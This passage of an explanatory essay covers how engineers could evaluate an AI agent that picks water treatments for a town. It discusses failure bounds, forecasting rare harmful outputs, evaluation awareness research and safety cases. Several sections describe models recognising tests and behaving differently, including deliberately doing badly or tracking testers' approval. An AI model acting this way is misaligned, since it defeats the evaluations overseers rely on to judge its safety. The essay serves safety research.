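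If people notice only a share d of the harms, the bound weakens to p ≈ 3/(dn). When they notice one harm in a hundred, it rises to 1 in 1,000. When they notice none, the record gives no bound, and the agent could be doing harm in every decision. For an illness that takes twelve years to appear, d is zero for most of that time, however careful the doctors are. The engineers could estimate d for lead poisoning from how often doctors have traced it to the water in the past, but they can't do this for an illness that nobody has linked to water.

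The rule also fails if the decisions aren't independent. If all 300,000 depend on the agent's judgement of 30 chemical reactions, and each judgement is either right every time or wrong every time, then n is effectively 30 and the bound rises to about 10%.

Treating the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry as independent gives a 95% interval of 20% to 29% for the share with real harm. When the researchers allowed for records that came from the same website, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%, as wide as one would expect from roughly 50 independent records.

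A clean record is also weak evidence about new kinds of decision. If all 300,000 decisions concerned familiar treatments, they give no bound on how often the agent will go wrong with treatment A.

Even when the bound holds, harm-averse and approval-tracking agents are about equally likely to produce a clean record.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers also need to know about failures that are too rare to appear in a small test but likely to appear among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict them. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produced a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one on another attempt. The method estimates the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability. Most of these probabilities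 are tiny, but a few are much larger, and the largest in a sample tends to grow predictably with the size of the sample.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier request. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that scores above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If ψₙ is the score that only one request in n exceeds, then

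log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

where a and b describe the fitted line. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies log p by the same fraction. The invented figures below use a fraction of three-quarters:

| Requests | log₁₀ of the highest elicitation probability | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | About 1 in 180 |
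| 100,000 | −1.69 | About 1 in 50 |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests could therefore expect a much riskier one among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

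The method has limits even for harms that people can see. It assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, and it is sensitive to chance because it relies on only ten scores. The largest deployments in the experiments were far smaller than real ones.

Hidden harms pose a more basic problem, because calculating an elicitation probability requires an indicator B that equals 1 when an answer shows the bad behaviour and 0 otherwise. In some experiments, researchers set B by checking whether the answer contained a telltale keyword. No one can write such a check for "recommends a treatment that will make people ill" without knowing which treatment that is. The engineers could set B to 1 whenever they disapproved of the agent's choice, but then they would be forecasting their own disapproval instead of harm.

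A harm can also be common but hidden. The agent might choose treatment A every time, so even ten test cases would contain the failure. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the engineers couldn't recognise the failure in the cases they already had.

They could instead build B from the agent's own forecasts. For example, B could equal 1 whenever the agent picks a treatment that, in a separate conversation, it predicted would cause at least five more illnesses per hundred people than the alternative. Jones and colleagues' method could then estimate how often the agent would do this across many more towns. This works only if the agent reports its forecasts honestly.

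### How well models recognise tests

All of these methods rely on an agent behaving in tests as it does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse, for instance because it concludes that no real person can get hurt.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test. Some questions were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have affected anyone in the real world. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

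The AUROC for distinguishing tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model had the highest AUROC. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and if the trend has continued, they are probably even better at recognising tests.

These scores are easy to distort. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real transcripts seemed. Every family of models they tried rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural. The scores also measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and only if it answers honestly. They don't show whether it would suspect a test unprompted, or act differently if it did.

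Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, and training a model on how tests work may make it score as safer even if it never mentions a test. But in open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

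### Awareness that a model does not mention

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Counting only these remarks can mislead. Donnelly and colleagues describe a result from the UK's AI Security Institute in which awareness would have appeared to fall between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but when the Institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time.

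Developers could look in a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could tell tests from other contexts in six open-weight models, with a best AUROC above 0.7 in each. The signal was present even before the models had any training as assistants. But to check whether a probe detects awareness of being tested, researchers need to know when the model was aware. Knowing which questions came from tests isn't enough, because a model may mistake a test question for an ordinary request.

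In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add "§" to an answer whenever it believed it was being tested. They did this with about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that behave this way. Further training made the model mention tests far less in its reasoning, but it kept using the symbol. The symbol therefore labelled awareness that the model seldom put into words.

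When the researchers told the model in a system prompt that it belonged to the invented family, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU exam questions but only 5.0% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. When the prompt also described the interaction as a test, the rate on harmful requests rose to 94.3%. When they told the model that the interaction was not a test, it used the symbol in fewer than 1% of its answers on every set of questions.

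The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. They compared linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. The best version of each had the following median AUROC across four sets of prompts:

| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
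| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

On one of the four sets, all three performed close to chance. The researchers chose these versions from many after seeing the results, so even the medians are probably too favourable.

Donnelly and colleagues studied only one model, and it responded mainly to questions that looked like an exam. In agent tasks, it seldom used the symbol even when told it was being tested, so the study shows little about agents like the town's. But the methods didn't reliably detect that the model had recognised the exam questions, even though these were easy to recognise. So if their agent's reasoning doesn't mention a test and a probe finds no sign that it recognised one, the engineers still can't assume it is unaware of being tested.

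### Which tests this weakens most

Evaluation awareness is most damaging to tests that use a model's choice in an invented scenario as evidence of its motives. These include ordinary harm benchmarks, the graded test with weakened overseers and the tests of whether aversion is stable across kinds of harm.

Test recognition is especially serious when the scenario includes a fictional overseer. In the refrigerant test with officials who dismiss the forecast of ozone loss, each refusal had a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8 in favour of harm-aversion. But if the approval-tracking model recognises that the officials are fictional, it may act to win the testers' approval instead. Suppose it recognises half of the tests and, in those, refuses as often as the harm-averse model. It then refuses 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of the time overall, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.8/0.45, or about 1.8.

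Awareness also affects the comparison of forecasts with choices, because a model that recognises both conversations as parts of a test may guess that someone will compare them. It matters less for tests of forecasting accuracy, since recognising a test doesn't enable a model to predict what will happen, although the model could deliberately do badly. Contradictions remain useful as evidence of carelessness, whether or not the model recognises the test.

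Choices made in ordinary use are the least affected by an agent's ability to recognise tests. The engineers can take 2,000 choices that the agent has already made for real towns, then describe the same treatments in new conversations and ask the agent how much illness each would cause. Even if the agent recognises these questions as a test, it can no longer change the choices. It could still adjust its forecasts to make the choices look good, so the engineers would need to check the forecasts separately.

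### Safety cases

Each kind of evidence has gaps, so developers need a way to combine several kinds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in safety-critical industries begin the case early in development and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

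The town's safety case might start with the claim that the agent is safe to choose water treatments, and divide it into three smaller claims:

1. The agent avoids harms that the engineers can recognise.
2. It avoids harms that it can predict and they can't.
3. If it makes a mistake, people will find out in time to change the treatment.

Benchmark scores and a clean record support the first claim. The second needs other evidence, such as a comparison of the agent's forecasts with its choices. The third might rest on regular blood tests, but a reviewer could object that doctors would test only for substances they already suspect. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, and they would have to answer it or admit that the claim is weak. If they left out the second claim, a reader could easily misread the evidence for the first as evidence about all harms.

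Li and colleagues recommend that when developers report benchmark results, they also report how easily models recognise each benchmark as a test. A safety case that relies on a test the model can easily recognise has to allow for the possibility that the model behaves differently in use.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 writes that the guidelines call for monitoring that catches known types of misbehaviour and for tracking whether models recognise tests. Under the guidelines, a second team member looks for flaws in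 the argument and writes a dissenting report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run.

A monitor for known types of misbehaviour would probably miss the choice of treatment A, because the agent would appear to be doing its job. The dissenting report makes more allowance for unexpected harms, since its writer can question any assumption, including the assumption that people would recognise a harm if they saw one. But the writer can't name a specific harm that nobody has foreseen.

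OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers catastrophic risks under Californian law and systemic risks under EU law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it defines systemic risk as a model "foreseeably" causing more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If that summary is accurate, the illness from treatment A might not count, however many people died, because no person foresaw it and it developed over twelve years. A lawyer could reply that the agent did foresee it. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, since replaced, set up separate work to identify new categories of risk, or "unknown unknowns".

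A well-written safety case may also hide how little its readers understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming more likely as developers work faster and use AI to write the documents. They propose that whoever approves a system should also write a statement listing what they understand, what they don't, and whether those gaps matter. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company but have not yet tested whether it reveals gaps in a real decision-maker's understanding. In the town, if the agent insisted on treatment B and nobody could explain why, the official in charge would have to write that down and decide whether to approve A anyway.
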